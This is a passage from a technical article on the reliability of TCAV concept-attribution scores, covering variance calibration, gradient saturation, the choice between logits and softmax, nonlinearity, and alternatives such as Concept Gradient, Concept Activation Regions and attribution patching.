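$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{s-1}}$$

With this $\alpha$, a single vector fitted to all the pictures gives the same score on average as $s$ separate runs, with no more variance.

For a neutral input, $\mu = 0$, the plain vote is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{4}$. The calibrated vote applies $\Phi$ to $\sqrt{N}S/\sigma$, which follows a standard normal distribution, so the result is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and has variance $\frac{1}{12}$. Calibration therefore reduces the standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.29.

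Neither variance depends on $N$. Schnoor and colleagues object to the plain count because a neutral input's vote stays just as random with more data. The same is true of the calibrated vote, except that it varies over an interval instead of taking one of two values. Holding $\alpha$ fixed while $N$ grows would make the variance vanish, but the score would then depend on the arbitrary scale of the sensitivities.

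The next table compares the methods for a neutral input and for one with a fairly clear positive sensitivity ($\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma = 2$). All four methods use the same total number of pictures.

| Vote | Mean, neutral | Variance, neutral | Mean, positive | Variance, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, one vector | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.98 | 0.022 |
| Multi-TCAV, 5 batches | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.81 | 0.030 |
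| Smooth, $\alpha^*$ for 5 batches | 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.81 | 0.015 |
| Smooth, calibrated $\alpha^\dagger$ | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.92 | 0.017 |

Splitting the pictures into batches makes the vote much less variable for the neutral input. For the positive input, however, the vote varies more than it does with a single vector, and its mean falls from 0.98 to 0.81.

### What the calibrated score measures

So far $\sigma$ has belonged to a single input. Across a class it varies, because an error in the concept vector matters more for some gradients than for others. The spread of sensitivities across the class can't stand in for it either, since that spread includes real differences between the images. Schnoor and colleagues therefore estimate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the concept vector once (it already reflects the number of pictures) and compute a separate standard error for each input $x_i$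 from its gradient $z_i$:

$$\tau_i = \sqrt{z_i^\top \Sigma\, z_i}, \qquad t_i = \frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi(\kappa\, t_i)$$

Here $m$ is the number of inputs. Setting $\kappa = 1$ gives the calibrated score, and $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ gives the one that matches Multi-TCAV. Rescaling the concept vector or the layer changes $S$ and $\tau$ by the same factor, so the score, like the plain count, does not depend on units.

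If the concept vector is a difference of averages, $t_i$ is the statistic of Welch's t-test. The dot product of each example picture's activation with the gradient $z_i$ gives one number per picture. The sensitivity is the average of these numbers over the concept pictures minus their average over the random pictures, and $\tau_i$ is the standard error of that difference. α-TCAV therefore in effect runs one significance test per input and averages the results.

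The calibrated score measures confidence in a sign, so it has the usual weakness of significance tests as measures of importance. A sensitivity of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.005 gives $t = 4$ and a vote of almost exactly 1. A sensitivity of 2 with a standard error of 2 gives $t = 1$ and a vote of 0.84, though the estimated effect is a hundred times larger. Schnoor and colleagues present the smooth score as taking magnitude into account, but it does so only relative to the noise.

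That confidence grows with the number of pictures even when the effect stays the same. For the input with $\mu/\sigma = 0.01$, a typical calibrated vote is 0.54 at $N = 100$, 0.84 at 10,000 and 1.00 at 1,000,000. With enough data, every vote except exact zeros reaches 0 or 1, and the score returns to the plain count. Concept A from the previous section, with a sensitivity of +0.01 on 90 images and −2 on the other ten, might get a modest score from a small sample, but its score would rise back to 0.90 as the sample grew.

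### A test on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on CUB-200-2011, which contains bird photographs with labelled attributes. They put a non-linear classification head on a fixed ResNet-18 and trained the head three times from different random seeds. For ten attributes and ten species, they drew 250 sets of example pictures at each of three sizes ($N$ = 40, 160 and 400) and computed every version of the score from the same draws, with five batches for Multi-TCAV.

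The results largely match the theory. The smooth score with $\alpha^*$ had nearly the same average as Multi-TCAV and the lowest variance, while the plain count had the highest variance. But the plain count's variance also fell as $N$ grew, though more slowly than $1/N$. The paper's introduction describes the plain verdict as a coin flip that more data can't fix. That is true for an input at exactly zero, but these bird classes evidently had few enough such inputs for more data to help.

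Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts. The rank correlation between the calibrated score and the plain count was close to 1, and so was the rank correlation between the $\alpha^*$ score and Multi-TCAV. An analyst who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts scores highest would gain little from the new formula.

To check calibration, they took the "true" sign for each input from a reference vector fitted to a much larger set of pictures. They graded the scores with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). They left out inputs whose reference sensitivity was within 2.576 standard errors of zero, so the test did not cover inputs whose sign was still uncertain with the larger set. On the rest, the calibrated score did best overall, provided that the reference vector was fitted by comparing all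 pictures that had the attribute with all pictures that lacked it.

Such a vector may partly encode species, because some species have a given attribute far more often than others. Schnoor and colleagues therefore built a second reference, which compares pictures with and without the attribute *within* each species and averages the differences. Against this reference, $\alpha^*$ was generally the safer choice. For some smoothed versions, the error in the class score increased slightly with more data, because reducing the noise moved the scores closer to the value for the original vector, which differs from the value for the species-balanced one.

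Smoothing or averaging cannot correct a vector that points in the wrong direction. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the direction can depend strongly on the "rather arbitrary" choice of non-concept examples, and demonstrate the danger with an adversarial attack. In the bird experiment, the two references sometimes gave considerably different shares of positive inputs, and comparing repeated runs would not reveal this difference.

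### Many small runs or one large one?

Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random pictures into more and more subsets, fitted a vector to each, and found that the variance of the average score kept falling, roughly in proportion to the number of subsets. They recommend many runs of modest size for a stable score, and a single large sample only when the analyst needs the vector itself, for example to steer a model. Schnoor and colleagues advise fitting one vector to all the data in either case and smoothing the count.

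Part of the disagreement is about the goal. Wenkmann and Garreau minimise variance, but low variance alone is a poor target, since a score that was always 0.5 would have none. Smaller runs have noisier vectors, which flip more signs and pull the average towards 0.5. In the positive example from the table, the mean vote is 0.98 with one vector, 0.81 with five batches and 0.67 with twenty. Splitting as advised will therefore give a reproducible number, but it may understate how consistent the concept's influence is. Two papers that use runs of different sizes will get different averages for the same network.

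The smooth score with $\alpha^*$ has a better argument behind it than Multi-TCAV. Schnoor and colleagues prove that it equals the expected Multi-TCAV score given the vector fitted to all the pictures, so it removes the extra randomness from how the pictures fall into batches. The proof covers the score of a whole class, including inputs that flip together. It assumes that the vectors are normally distributed with a known covariance, which in practice has to be estimated.

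Random pictures are usually cheap, however, so many analysts have no fixed budget to split. They can make each run large *and* do many of them, which reduces both the variance and the pull towards 0.5. What they usually lack is concept pictures, and the two papers treat these differently. Wenkmann and Garreau use the same concept pictures in every run, as Kim and colleagues do, while Schnoor and colleagues treat them as a random sample too. For a difference of averages, with $n_1$ random pictures and $n_2$ concept pictures, the covariance of the vector is

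$$\Sigma = \frac{\Sigma_1}{n_1} + \frac{\Sigma_2}{n_2}$$

where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the covariances of the random and the concept activations. With 50 pictures of each kind and equally spread activations, half of the vector's variance comes from the concept pictures. With 5,000 random pictures and the same 50 concept pictures, 99% of it does.

Refitting the vector against new random pictures doesn't show how much the score depends on the choice of concept pictures. An analyst could run TCAV 500 times with the same 50 photographs of stripes, get almost the same score every time, and still get a quite different score with another 50. When Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept pictures, larger sets generally made the vectors and sensitivities more stable, although the scores improved less smoothly. The per-input standard errors in α-TCAV include noise from both the random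 pictures and the concept pictures, which is probably the best practical reason to compute them. An analyst who prefers the plain count could still use them to report how many inputs have a sensitivity within two standard errors of zero.

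## What happens when the model's response to a concept is saturated?

A sign-count score can be misleading even when the concept vector is perfect and there is no sampling noise. Suppose a network needs a certain amount of stripes to recognise a zebra, and more stripes make no difference. In a picture with plenty of stripes, a small step towards more stripes doesn't change the output, so the gradient along the concept vector is zero. This is called saturation, where the output no longer responds to small changes in something that helped produce it.

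Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made the argument about input features such as pixels, and credited earlier work by Shrikumar and colleagues with reporting the problem. Their example is a network with one input and one rectified linear unit (ReLU):

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output is 1, compared with 0 at the baseline $x = 0$. Sundararajan and colleagues require that if an input differs from a baseline in only one feature, and the two outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. A plain gradient fails this requirement because it depends only on how the output changes very close to the input.

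Their function is the same as $\min(x, 1)$, which makes it easy to carry over to concepts. Let $a$ be the amount of stripes in a picture, let the zebra logit be $\min(a, 1)$, and let every zebra picture have $a = 3$. The concept vector points straight along $a$. Every concept sensitivity is zero, and since a zero counts as a negative vote, the sign-count score is 0. Yet removing the stripes lowers the logit by

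$$\min(3, 1) - \min(0, 1) = 1$$

which is the whole of it. On the usual reading, a score of 0 means that stripes count against zebra.

Counting each zero as 1/2 moves the score to the neutral value, which is also wrong. Also scoring the reversed vector would show that all the sensitivities are zero, but a network whose zebra logit ignores stripes gives the same pair of zeros. The two networks have identical sensitivities to stripes at these pictures, so no summary of those sensitivities can distinguish the networks. Integrated gradients can distinguish them because they also use gradients further from the picture.

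### Zebra pictures are the worst place to look

TCAV computes its gradients on pictures of the class. If a concept is typical of the class, these pictures contain the most of it, so the response is most likely to be saturated there. A horse picture has $a = 0$, where the slope of the zebra logit is 1. The score for the zebra logit would therefore be 1 on 100 horse pictures, while it is 0 on 100 zebra pictures.

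In a mixed collection, better photographs of zebras can make stripes look less important. Suppose 20 of 100 photographs show zebras so far away that $a = 0.5$, and the other 80 are close-ups with $a = 3$. The score is 0.2, and replacing the distant shots with more close-ups lowers it to 0.

The score also depends on the choice of layer. Suppose $u = \min(a, 1)$ is an activation in the next layer and the zebra logit equals $u$. A concept vector fitted in that layer points along $u$ and gets a score of 1, while one layer earlier the score is 0. Aslam and colleagues list this kind of disagreement between layers among TCAV's main problems. In their experiments, scores from up to four layers before the penultimate layer mostly differed from the penultimate layer's scores by less than 0.25 on average, and earlier layers agreed less with it. Saturation could be one reason, though layers may also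 disagree because they encode different things.

Moving to the last layer doesn't really solve the problem, because the score of 1 there describes what would happen if $u$ rose above 1, and no picture can raise $u$ that high.

### Shrinking slopes and flat ones

The effect of saturation on the score depends on how the response levels off. The next table compares five invented networks in which the zebra logit depends only on stripes. Every zebra picture again has $a = 3$, so the mean sensitivity is the slope at that point.

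| Zebra logit | Slope at $a = 3$ | Sign-count score | Drop in logit without stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1a$ | 0.10 | 1 | 0.30 |
| $1 - e^{-a}$ | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 |
| $\min(a, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| $\min(a, 1) - 0.01a$ | −0.01 | 0 | 0.97 |
| $1 - \text{GELU}(1 - a)$ | −0.09 | 0 | 0.89 |

The curve $1 - e^{-a}$ flattens gradually, so its slope shrinks but stays positive, and the count is 1. The count does better than the mean here. The mean sensitivity to stripes is half that in the network with $0.1a$, even though removing stripes lowers the output three times as much.

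That advantage shrinks with the slope, because a saturated input has a sensitivity close to zero, and a small error can change its sign. Suppose the logit is $1 - e^{-a} - g$, where $g$ is the amount of grassland. If sampling noise tilts the stripes vector three degrees towards grassland, the sensitivity at $a = 3$ becomes $0.0497 - 0.0523$, which is negative. All the zebra pictures have the same gradient, so the score drops from 1 to 0. At $a = 0$, where the slope is still 1, the sign would change only with a tilt of more than 45 degrees.

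A ReLU produces the flat kind of saturation. In the original example, the unit receives $1 - a$, which is −2 at $a = 3$, so it is off and passes on no gradient. In a large network, a unit that is off blocks only the paths that run through it. The fourth row adds one other path, along which stripes lower the logit very slightly. Because the main path is flat, the minor one determines the gradient's sign, and the score is 0 even though the concept adds 0.97 to the logit. Scoring the reversed vector doesn't reveal the problem this time. It gives 1, so the two scores add up to 1, just as they would if the concept consistently lowered the logit.

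This is probably the more common danger in trained networks, since an exact zero requires every path to be flat or the paths to cancel. It also fits Sundararajan and colleagues' practical complaint that saturation makes gradients focus on irrelevant features.

A smooth activation function doesn't guarantee the correct sign either. BERT and many other language models use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs before returning to it. The last row of the table shows the original example with GELU. The logit rises above its plateau and then falls back towards it, so at $a = 3$ more stripes lower the logit a little, and every zebra is counted as evidence against stripes.

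### Logit, probability or loss?

A network has another place to saturate, after the logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A zebra probability of 0.999 can barely rise, even if the zebra logit is still increasing steeply. *Best of both worlds* applies the saturation argument to concepts, arguing that a step towards a concept might raise a prediction from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92, and that the concept sensitivity doesn't show how large a role the concept played.

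Differentiating the probability can also change the sign. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work through the derivative. Raising a class's own logit raises its probability at the rate $p_k(1 - p_k)$, and raising the logit of another class $j$ lowers it at the rate $p_k p_j$. A step along the concept vector changes every logit at once, each at its own rate $S_j$, the concept sensitivity of class $j$. Adding up the effects gives

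$$\frac{dp_k}{dv} = p_k(1 - p_k)S_k - \sum_{j \neq k} p_k p_j S_j = p_k\left(S_k - \sum_j p_j S_j\right)$$

where the last sum runs over all classes, including $k$. The probability rises only if the class's own logit rises faster than the average logit, weighted by probability.

Take a picture with a zebra probability of 0.9 and a horse probability of 0.1. Suppose a step towards stripes raises the zebra logit at a rate of 1 and the horse logit at a rate of 3. The weighted average is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.2$, so the zebra probability changes at a rate of

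$$0.9 \times (1 - 1.2) = -0.18$$

A step of 0.1 would lower it from 0.90 to about 0.88. The logit votes yes and the probability votes no.

The third candidate is the cross-entropy loss, which training usually minimises. For a picture of class $k$, the loss is $-\log p_k$, and its derivative is the probability's derivative multiplied by $-1/p_k$. In the example it is $0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2$, so the loss rises as the probability falls. Since $1/p_k$ is always positive, the loss and the probability give the same direction of influence once the code accounts for the minus sign.

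| Output | Derivative towards stripes | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra logit | +1 | Yes |
| Zebra probability | −0.18 | No |
| Cross-entropy loss for zebra | +0.2 | No |

Rearranging the formula separates the saturation from the sign:

$$\frac{dp_k}{dv} = p_k(1 - p_k)(S_k - R_k)$$

Here $R_k$ is the average sensitivity of the other classes, weighted by their probabilities. The factor $p_k(1 - p_k)$ falls from 0.25 at $p_k = 0.5$ to about 0.001 at $p_k = 0.999$, but it never changes the derivative's sign. Pictures that the model classifies confidently therefore contribute almost nothing to a mean of probability derivatives, but they count as much as any other picture when signs are counted. The logit and probability derivatives have opposite signs exactly when $S_k$ lies between zero and $R_k$.

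### Which output should the analyst differentiate?

Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities to logits, partly because the loss depends only on the correct class's probability but on all of the logits. They also point out that raising every logit by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged. If making pictures sharper had this effect, sharpness would get a logit score of 1 for zebra, horse and teapot.

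They make an exception for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, which may do better with logits. One example is Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the image regions behind a prediction. The exception matters less for a sign count, which gives a tiny derivative the same weight as a large one. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same identity for Grad-CAM. The heatmap for a class's probability is its logit heatmap minus the probability-weighted logit heatmaps of the other classes. The subtraction removes regions that support a competing class.

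The probability seems the better choice for questions about what the network predicts, but the score then depends on which other classes are likely for each picture. If we add a teapot class whose logit does not respond to stripes, another zebra picture might have a teapot probability of 0.1 and a horse probability near 0. For this picture, the zebra probability rises with stripes at a rate of $0.9 \times 0.1 \times (1 - 0) = 0.09$, so the picture counts as positive. The score partly measures how many zebra pictures look more like horses than like teapots. This dependence can occur even under a linear head, where the logit score has to be 0 or 1.

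Rounding can also flip a vote. In single precision, a common number format, a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 becomes exactly 1. The factor $1 - p_k$ is then zero, and the zebra logit drops out of the computed gradient. If the horse probability is 0.00000001 and the sensitivities are 1 for zebra and 0.5 for horse, the true derivative is positive, but the computed one is negative because it contains only the horse term. The loss has the same problem, but the logit avoids it.

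### What the code differentiates

The formula that Kim and colleagues published uses the logit, but according to the documentation of PyTorch Concepts, their official code differentiates the softmax cross-entropy loss of the target class. This explains the reversed signs in the code quoted in *Gradient of activation arrays*, and it means that the code's votes match those of the probability. If every zebra picture were like the one in the zebra and horse example, the published formula would give stripes a score of 1 and the code would give 0.

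PyTorch Concepts follows the paper by default. To reproduce the official code, users have to supply a function that returns the negative loss for each input.

Captum differentiates whatever number the model returns for the target class. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet* labels that network's main output "logits", so Captum matches the paper for this model. If a model ends in a softmax layer, Captum differentiates the probability instead. Two analysts could therefore get different scores for the same network and concept vector if one used Captum and the other used the official code.

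Adapting the code to a new model can introduce another version of this problem. *InceptionV3 keras v2.2.4 public image model wrapper for TCAV*, a script that Gareth001 shared in 2019, feeds the network's softmax output into a loss function that expects logits and applies softmax again. In the script's two-class example, the second softmax shrinks the gradient without changing its sign, but with three or more classes it can change the sign and therefore the votes.

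### How often does this happen?

As of 2026, no one seems to have published measurements of how often concept sensitivities are zero or near zero in trained networks. Schnoor and colleagues don't report in their main text how many inputs had a zero gradient. Wenkmann and Garreau found plateaus in the variance of the score, which suggest that borderline inputs are common in some networks. But the plateaus can't be used to tell whether an input is borderline because the network doesn't respond to the concept or because its response has levelled off.

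Some researchers avoid plain gradients anyway. *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (Obadic, Levering and colleagues, 2024) applies TCAV to networks that predict household income in Paris and liveability in Dutch cities from aerial photographs. The researchers replaced the gradient with integrated gradients to reduce the "problematic locality of plain gradients", relying on the general argument from Sundararajan and colleagues.

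Counting small sensitivities isn't enough to measure saturation, because what counts as "small" depends on the scale of the layer. A sensitivity can also be many standard errors from zero and still be a fraction of what it was before the response levelled off. It is better to compare the mean sensitivity with the mean for the same logit, layer and concept vector on pictures with little of the concept, since the units cancel in the ratio. With the curve $1 - e^{-a}$, the mean sensitivity is 1 on horses and 0.05 on zebras. A twentyfold drop like that would be a good reason to suspect saturation, but it wouldn't prove it, because horses and zebras also differ in ways unrelated to stripes.

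## How far from an input does a gradient still describe the model?

A response to a concept can do worse than level off. It can rise to a peak and then fall. Suppose that some stripes suggest a zebra but a great many suggest wallpaper, so that the zebra logit is

$$4a - a^2$$

where $a$ is the amount of stripes. The derivative is $4 - 2a$, which is −2 at $a = 3$. Yet the logit is 3 at that point and 0 without stripes, so the presence of stripes contributed +3. If every zebra picture has $a = 3$, the sign-count score is 0. If every picture has $a = 1$, stripes contribute the same +3, but the derivative is +2 and the score is 1.

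The derivative of −2 is correct for small steps. At $a = 3$, removing a few stripes does raise the logit, and it stays above 3 until the analyst has removed 2 units. Only a longer step lowers it. A Taylor expansion along the concept vector shows how this happens. For a step of length $d$,

$$h_k(f(x) + dv) - h_k(f(x)) = d\,S(x) + \frac{d^2}{2}\,C(x) + \dots$$

Here $C(x) = v^\top H v$ is the curvature along the vector, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the logit's second derivatives. The dots stand for terms in $d^3$ and higher powers. TCAV keeps only $S(x)$. In the example, $S = -2$ and $C = -2$. Removing all the stripes means $d = -3$, which makes the first term +6 and the second −9, so the logit falls by 3.

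The first term grows in proportion to $d$ and the second in proportion to $d^2$, so the first dominates when the step is short enough. If the higher terms are negligible, the concept sensitivity has the right sign for any step shorter than $2|S|/|C|$, which is 2 in the example. For the same curvature, this distance shrinks as $|S|$ shrinks, so borderline inputs are also the ones whose gradients give the right sign over the shortest distance.

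### Kinks instead of curves

At any activation in a ReLU network, some of the later units are on and the rest are off. As long as that pattern stays the same and the network's other operations are linear, the logit is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. The activations that share a pattern form a linear region. Within a region, the gradient predicts changes in the logit exactly, so all of the error comes from crossing into other regions.

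For example, if the zebra logit is $2a - 3\,\text{ReLU}(a - 2)$, its slope is 2 below $a = 2$ and −1 above it. At $a = 3$ the logit is 3, as before, and extrapolating from the slope of −1 predicts that removing all the stripes would raise it by 3. Removing them actually lowers it by 3, because the logit rises by 1 as $a$ drops from 3 to 2, then falls by 4 as $a$ drops from 2 to 0.

The second derivative at $a = 3$ is zero, so adding the curvature term would not improve the estimate or reveal the error. In a large network, a step can cross a boundary whenever one of thousands of units switches on or off. Most of these crossings change the slope only slightly. The gradient can stay accurate across many crossings if the changes cancel, but even a few can make it inaccurate if they all shift the slope in the same direction.

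### The distance between stripes and no stripes

Kim and colleagues call TCAV a "global perturbation method" because it moves inputs towards a concept. But the formula takes the limit as the step shrinks to zero, whereas striped and unstriped pictures are a finite distance apart. An analyst can estimate this distance by subtracting the average activation of unstriped pictures from that of striped ones and taking the dot product of the difference with the concept vector. If the result is 3 and the slope reverses after 1, the score describes a much smaller change than people usually have in mind.

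A long straight step may also end at an activation that no picture produces. A layer that ends in ReLUs never outputs a negative number. If the activation is (0.2, 1.5, 0.4) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0), subtracting one unit of the concept gives (−0.4, 0.7, 0.4), which the layer can't output. Even without negative entries, the result may combine values that never occur together. Pictures without stripes also differ from striped ones in shading and edges, and moving in a fixed direction can't reproduce the resulting changes in the activations.

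Training gives a network no particular reason to behave sensibly at such points. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) repeats a related warning that zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero, can push a model outside its normal range of activations and break it even when the component is unimportant. So even a perfect Taylor expansion would only give the logit at a point on the line, which may differ from the logit for a real zebra without stripes.

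### When the concept is not one direction

In the examples so far, the concept vector was right but the model's response was not linear. TCAV also requires that a single direction can represent the concept. This may not hold even when the head is linear and the gradient is exact at every distance.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, illustrate this with tigers, zebras, lions and cows. A linear head needs activations that separate the four animals, but the two striped animals need not fall on the same side of a flat boundary. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). The striped and unstriped animals both have an average activation of (0, 0), so subtracting the averages gives no direction. No linear classifier for stripes gets more than three of the four groups right. Yet the layer encodes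 stripes perfectly, since the product of the two numbers is 1 for striped animals and −1 for the others.

### Concept Gradient

One reply is to let the direction vary from picture to picture. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, replace the linear classifier with a neural network trained to predict the concept. Let $c$ be the part of that network that turns an activation into a predicted amount of the concept. For a single concept, the Concept Gradient is

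$$\text{CG}(x) = \frac{\nabla c \cdot \nabla h_k}{\lVert \nabla c \rVert^2}$$

with both gradients taken at $f(x)$. Many small steps raise $c$ by the same amount, because movement perpendicular to $\nabla c$ leaves the concept unchanged to first order. Bai and colleagues choose the shortest of these steps, which is $\nabla c / \lVert \nabla c \rVert^2$ per unit of concept. Its dot product with the logit's gradient is the change in the logit per unit of concept.

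If $c$ is linear with weight vector $w$, the formula reduces to $S(x) / \lVert w \rVert$. This has the same sign as the concept sensitivity, so counting signs would give the same score. Its size is more useful than the size of the concept sensitivity, because doubling every number in the layer leaves it unchanged. In an example from the paper, two concepts have true effects of 0.1 and 1 on the output, but at a rescaled layer their concept sensitivities are 10 and 1, which reverses the order. The Concept Gradient gives 0.1 and 1.

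In the layer with four animals, let $c$ be the product of the two numbers and let the zebra logit be minus their sum. At a zebra, both gradients are (−1, −1) and the Concept Gradient is 1, so the method detects the influence of stripes that a linear classifier would miss. At a cow, the Concept Gradient is 0, even though moving the cow to the zebra cluster would raise the zebra logit by 2 and moving it to the tiger cluster, which is also striped, would lower it by 2. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes require interventions.

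Their first experiment used an output that was a weighted sum of two concepts, each a sine of one input. The mean squared error of the estimated influence was 0.0036 with the Concept Gradient and 0.035 with concept vectors at the best of three layers. Because the output was a weighted sum, its true slope with respect to each concept was the same at every distance from the input. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can handle a nonlinear concept, not whether a gradient stays accurate over a long step.

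The second experiment used bird photographs with 112 labelled attributes. For each photograph, Bai and colleagues ranked the attributes by their influence on the predicted species and checked how many of the bird's labelled attributes were among the top 30. Ranking by the Concept Gradient placed about 98% of them in the top 30 in all three networks tested, while ranking by concept vectors placed between 61% and 73% there.

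That is a large gap, but a method can score well on this measure by finding attributes that the bird has, whether or not the network uses them. The result also depends on the concept network's starting weights, which are normally copied from the bird classifier. In a version of the test that took gradients at the input, starting from general image-recognition weights instead cut the share found from 87% to 58%, although the concept network's accuracy fell only from 97% to 92%. Some of the agreement between the two gradients may therefore come from the networks' shared starting weights.

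Explaining several concepts together is harder. If the output is $x_0 + x_1$ and the concepts are $x_0$ and $x_0 + 0.1x_1$, each concept has a Concept Gradient of about 1 when treated separately. The joint version holds one concept fixed while the other changes, and gives −9 for the first and 10 for the second. Both sets of values are mathematically correct. On the bird data, the joint version found only 31% of the attributes, so Bai and colleagues recommend treating concepts one at a time.

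### Concept Activation Regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar give up the direction altogether and represent a concept as a region of activation space. They start from a kernel, a function that measures how close two activations are. Their usual choice is

$$\kappa(u, u') = e^{-\gamma^2 \lVert u - u' \rVert^2}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly closeness fades with distance. With $n$ examples $p_i$ that have the concept and $n$ examples $q_i$ that lack it, the concept density at an activation $u$ is

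$$\rho(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(u, p_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(u, q_i)$$

The density is positive where concept examples predominate. To avoid comparing every new activation with every example, they draw the region's border with a support vector classifier that uses the same kernel. The region $R$ can consist of separate pieces, such as one around the tigers and another around the zebras. The class score is then

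$$\text{TCAR} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : f(x) \in R\}|}{|X_k|}$$

TCAR is still a count, but it uses neither the gradient nor the logit. It avoids both linearity assumptions by measuring whether the network encodes a concept instead of whether the concept influences the logit. In the toy network whose zebra logit was $3g$, which encodes stripes but doesn't use them to compute the logit, nearly all zebra pictures would fall in the stripes region, so the score would be close to 1.

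As a description of encoding, the method works well. With 200 examples on each side, the kernel classifier was substantially more accurate than a linear one on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and birds, especially in later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared both class scores with the share of each class's examples that human annotators had marked as showing the concept. The correlations were:

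| Data | TCAR | Sign-count score |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAR is close to a direct estimate of that share, so its high correlations are unsurprising. The sign count estimates something else. Its score linking yellow wings to American crows may well be a mistake, but we can't tell from the birds' labels what a network responds to.

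An appendix to the paper restores the link to the output. It uses the gradient of the density as a local concept vector and takes its dot product with the gradient of the class output:

$$S(x) = \nabla \rho \cdot \nabla h_k$$

With the linear kernel $\kappa(u, u') = u \cdot u'$, the density's gradient is the average activation of the concept examples minus that of the other examples, which is one of the standard concept vectors. With the curved kernel, the direction can differ between tigers and zebras. But this version again relies on local gradients, and it uses two of them. The density's gradient is zero at the peak of a cluster of striped examples, so the most typical zebras may have no clear direction towards stripes. The gradient also vanishes far from all the examples, where the density is flat.

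### How well do gradients predict effects in language models?

Researchers have measured how far gradients can be trusted in language models. Their standard experiment is activation patching. They run a model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its activation on a second prompt, and record how much the output changes. A component may be a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information between words. Every component needs its own run, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a 1,024-token prompt in one large model in *AtP* (2024).

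Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a single gradient calculation. If $\delta$ is the difference between a component's two activations and $M$ is the output, the estimated effect is $\nabla M \cdot \delta$, which is again the first term of the Taylor expansion. If $\delta$ were a step of length $d$ along a concept vector, the estimate would be $d \times S(x)$. Attribution patching therefore has the same error as using a concept sensitivity to predict the effect of a realistic step.

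Kramár and colleagues found the method very useful for shortlisting important components, but they identified two ways it misses some. One is saturation in the attention step, which they fixed by recomputing that step exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. The other is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. For example, if a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its true effect is +1. If the gradient estimate of the second effect is 20% too large, the total estimate is 10 − 10.8 = −0.8, which has the wrong sign. To find such cases, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

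Hanna and colleagues describe a case in which the gradient fails for every component at once. A common measure of a replacement's effect is the divergence between the model's new output probabilities and its original ones. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient at the original prompt is also zero. Gradients from points between the two prompts avoid the problem. On several tasks, averaging these gradients identified sets of connections that reproduced GPT-2's behaviour better than those found with the plain gradient.

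Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated effects with measured effects in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error using the gradient alone was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. They then added the curvature term, either once for the whole step or separately for each of five shorter steps.

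| Model and task | Gradient only | With curvature, one step | With curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, choosing a later year | 7.4% | 0.6% | not reported |
| GPT-2, working out which person is meant | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, working out which person is meant | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

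Curvature explains most of the error in the first two rows. In the third, the step is so long that a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. The factual tasks are harder to interpret. The corrected estimate should converge on the measured effect given enough short steps, so a 64% error after five steps means either that the response changes very abruptly or that some of the error has another source.

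Zhang and Wang also derive a warning score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. For $4a - a^2$ at $a = 3$, with all the stripes removed, the score is 9/6 = 1.5. Any value above 1 means the curvature could reverse the sign. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although most of the flagged estimates were fine. The score would help little with the logits of a pure ReLU network, where the curvature is zero almost everywhere.

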